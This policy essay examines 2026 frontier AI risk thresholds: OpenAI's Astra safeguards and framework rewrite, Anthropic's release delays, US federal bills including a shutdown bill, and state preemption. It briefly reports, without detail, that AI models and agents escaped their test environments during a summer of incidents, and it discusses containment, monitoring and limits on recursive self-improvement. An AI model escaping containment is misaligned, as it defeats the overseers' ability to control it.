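Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose an "efficacy threshold", or pass mark, for each safeguard. *Path to Astra* gives results but no pass marks. It shows that Astra did better than Sol, but not whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass, a narrow pass or a figure adopted as the standard after the result was known. Khlaaf and West's insistence on setting the target first applies here.

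OpenAI reduced the remaining risk by restricting access. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions at first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue would follow. Fortune (2026) described the restricted release as a change in OpenAI's launch strategy. The company accepted a later release and a less convenient product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

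### A rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and explained that models were reaching thresholds mostly written in 2023. OpenAI presented the change as part of a general tightening of its standards.

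By early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it currently contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects against misuse after release. This document does not appear to replace the framework, so it is too early to say whether the new version will loosen or tighten the Critical threshold.

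The timing is itself a problem, because OpenAI now knows exactly how much each possible wording would restrict it. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, when it would not have known this. If the new text limited Critical to attacks on military networks, for example, Astra's successors might drop to High and no longer need safeguards during development. If the text kept the present definition and made the August controls a written standard, OpenAI would have tightened the framework, because outsiders could check the company against that standard. The easiest thing to check will be whether the new text includes the word "halt."

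There are also good reasons to change the text. OpenAI wants the new framework to reflect the environments where models operate, which is close to the attention to context that Khlaaf and West ask for. The Hugging Face incident showed that this change was necessary.

Two other things make OpenAI's commitments harder to judge. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but said that it included practices beyond what the law requires. Some of its promises may therefore have no legal force, as with Anthropic's two documents.

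### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows that a company's decisions may depend little on its written thresholds. From February to June, the company held back its Mythos-class models because of the danger of cyberattacks, which its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covered. It then withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a government order. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the order only required Anthropic to cut off foreign users, but the company suspended access for everyone to avoid breaking it by accident. Because Anthropic withdrew the models to comply with the order, the withdrawal isn't evidence of how much risk the company itself would tolerate.

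The delay of 30 November was voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limited its employees' use of it. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

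That reason concerns the quality of the safeguards, not a capability threshold. It was a sensible reason to wait, and the limit on internal use addresses a danger that release rules miss. But outsiders don't know what standard the classifiers failed to meet, so they couldn't have predicted the delay from a published number and won't be able to confirm that the classifiers have passed when it ends.

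Anthropic also took steps on AI that speeds up AI research, where it had loosened its policy in February. It will experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones. If a generation of models takes three months, the wait would slow the cycle by about 15%. Staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They may notice things that a published report would leave out.

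Both companies accepted real setbacks, so these cases contradict the simplest prediction, that a developer will ignore or redefine a threshold as soon as it becomes a burden. They are a fairly weak test, though, because caution may have served the companies better than pressing ahead. Models from several companies had escaped their test environments that summer, Congress was considering new laws, and the government had shown in June that it could take a model off the market. The delays also lasted only weeks or a few months, and Johnson reads Amodei as suggesting that Anthropic would not hold back while competitors overtook it.

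### Federal bills from June to October

In March 2026 the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the mood began to change in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and that the change was clearest among Trump's own officials. This was before any of the summer's break-ins, so a demonstration of what a model could do seems to have prompted the change.

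In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, its main provisions would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a frontier framework and safety reports, report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and undergo audits by organisations that the centre licenses. Developers would write their own frameworks, as in California, but the audit requirement went further than California's law.

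The next version, the FRONTIER Act, was stricter. Obernolte introduced it in July, and its text is dated 22 July (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), large developers would still write their own frameworks and catastrophic-risk thresholds, but these would have to meet federal minimum requirements, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

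A federal minimum could work like the floor that bank regulators eventually put under banks' own estimates of risk. A developer could choose a stricter threshold but not a looser one. The effect would depend on how strict the minimum is. The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the levels of computing power, revenue and spending at which its rules apply, which would loosen the rules for any company that fell below the new levels.

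The Hugging Face incident became public that same week, so it probably came too late to explain the stricter text. Its effect is clearer on a bill that members of both parties introduced on 23 July, because the sponsors cited the incident, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm". Rep. Lieu's office also cited the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The power to shut down a system is useful in an emergency, but it does not give developers a risk limit in advance.

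In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the part federal testing would play in Cantwell's framework.

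None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* had said Congress was unlikely to pass anything before the November election. The Democrats won the House, and Johnson recalls that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

### Whether federal law would override state law

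The June draft would restrict state laws on frontier models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

Critics of the override worry that Congress will replace strong state rules with weak national ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and at least 17 other organisations made this point in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could build on. Anthropic took a similar position in June, asking Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

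Londoño (2026) takes the opposing view in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, arguing that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. This is reasonable for reporting forms and deadlines, where uniformity saves work and loses little safety. The argument is weaker for thresholds, because a developer that meets the strictest state's threshold has usually met the others as well.

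A federal override would mainly cost states the ability to respond later. It would displace less of their current thresholds than critics imply, because California and New York both let developers set their own, and federal minimums could even be tighter. But suppose a federal minimum let a company release a model that blocked 90% of dangerous requests, and an accident then convinced California that 99% was necessary. Under the override, California might have to wait up to three years or persuade Congress to act. A weak threshold could therefore weaken later regulation directly, even without a military precedent.

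### A proposal for government-set hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal that circulated in Washington in November, comes closest to what Khlaaf and West wanted. Its complaint that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" is nearly the same as their first claim. It would treat AI as the United States treats nuclear materials, pathogens and weapons.

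Federal agencies would define a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each level with its own safeguards. The agencies, including NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies while models were still in development, with full access to the models and facilities. Their presence would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's trouble began in an internal test.

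The proposal also has separate rules for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions. These systems would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use, as new weapons do. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, and those that knowingly hid serious ones could face civil liability and penalties. Most other federal proposals cover only commercial models. This one avoids confusing the two kinds of national-security risk by giving military reliability its own rules.

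The AI scale would not supply everything Khlaaf and West asked for. The Department of Energy categorises nuclear facilities by how far the consequences of an accident could reach, not by how likely an accident is. An AI scale on the same model would be a public capability threshold, and somebody would still have to decide how much risk was tolerable at each level. Defence and intelligence agencies would also help to write the scale, whereas Khlaaf and West wanted a civilian process. The timetable also looks optimistic, since the NRC took almost six years to get from its advisers' first full proposal to its final safety goals.

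*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examines ten gaps in British AI policy. The first is the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks". Others include the need for independent checks of companies' claims, controls on internal use and training, and a power to stop a dangerous model. The committee cannot legislate, but its members are elected, so its order of priorities is closer to Starr's than anything the Seoul summit produced.

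### What developers asked for

Developers also wanted more from governments than they had in 2023, though their requests did not grow steadily. In June, Anthropic called for compulsory independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and for a legal power to block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk (Quartz, 2026). The draft bill it promoted in October was narrower, allowing the government to act only if catastrophe was imminent. Critics called the bill autocratic and said it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

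The objection to the word "imminent" is stronger than the objection to counting deaths, since any risk threshold stated honestly has to specify a harm. An official could have known in August that Astra might be dangerous without being able to show that an attack was about to happen. A rule that applies only when harm is imminent would have little effect during training, when precautions are easiest to add.

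In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive went further again. He proposed five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors
- measures to pace the whole frontier of AI

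Amodei described two ways that a law could slow AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training and releasing new models until they had matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making safety technology work, and that he suggested letting a federal centre decide when a pause is necessary. The second approach resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February because of its competitors' conduct, but a law would bind those competitors too.

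The proposal is therefore consistent with Anthropic's explanation that the problem is collective. It could also benefit the company commercially, because a leading developer keeps its lead if every developer has to slow down equally. That is a reason for someone other than the leading developers to set any limit on the speed of development, though not a reason to reject a limit.

OpenAI has been less specific about limits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's earlier blueprint for a federal framework and found that the most important requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, depended on methods that did not yet exist. It said the blueprint "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI asks governments to set security requirements for developers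 and for the companies that host or use their models, and promises proposals on pacing the frontier "soon".

### How far the failures raised ambitions

These are the main American proposals, in the order in which they appeared:

| Proposal, 2026 | Who would set the limit | The government's main new power |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | The developer | To license auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | To enforce those requirements, with yearly independent audits |
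| "Kill switch" bill, July | The Department of Homeland Security | To order a shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Congress, which would define an imminent catastrophe | To block a model |
| Hazard-level proposal, November | Federal agencies | To station examiners inside companies |

The later proposals generally give the government more to do, so the developers' loose thresholds did not stop politicians and campaigners from asking for stricter ones. Visible events are the most likely cause of these proposals. The sponsors of the shutdown bill cited the Hugging Face incident, the organisations that wrote to the Senate cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents", and the British committee mentioned AI agents that broke out of test environments. Nobody can know what the same people would have proposed if developers had published strict numerical thresholds in 2023. They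 might have asked for more or seen less need for a law.

Strict laws are also much harder to pass than to call for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares proposals up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The summer's incidents came after that analysis, and Congress has not yet shown whether they changed the pattern.

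Developers still supply many of the terms. Both versions of the Obernolte bill are built around the frontier framework, a type of document that companies invented. Anthropic brought in outside evaluators before any law required them, then proposed making them a legal requirement. Even ARI (2026), which wants binding federal standards for every developer's framework, would base those standards partly on "best industry practice". Its August blueprint would also draw on government analysis and independent expertise, and would have government examiners check the result.

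Regulators can't avoid borrowing some practices from AI companies, because the companies know most about their own models, and good practices are worth copying. Borrowing thresholds is riskier than borrowing methods, because even the best frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were much weaker on analysing risk than on governance. A regulator that adopts best industry practice can therefore learn a good deal about committees, audits and reporting, but very little about how much risk to accept.
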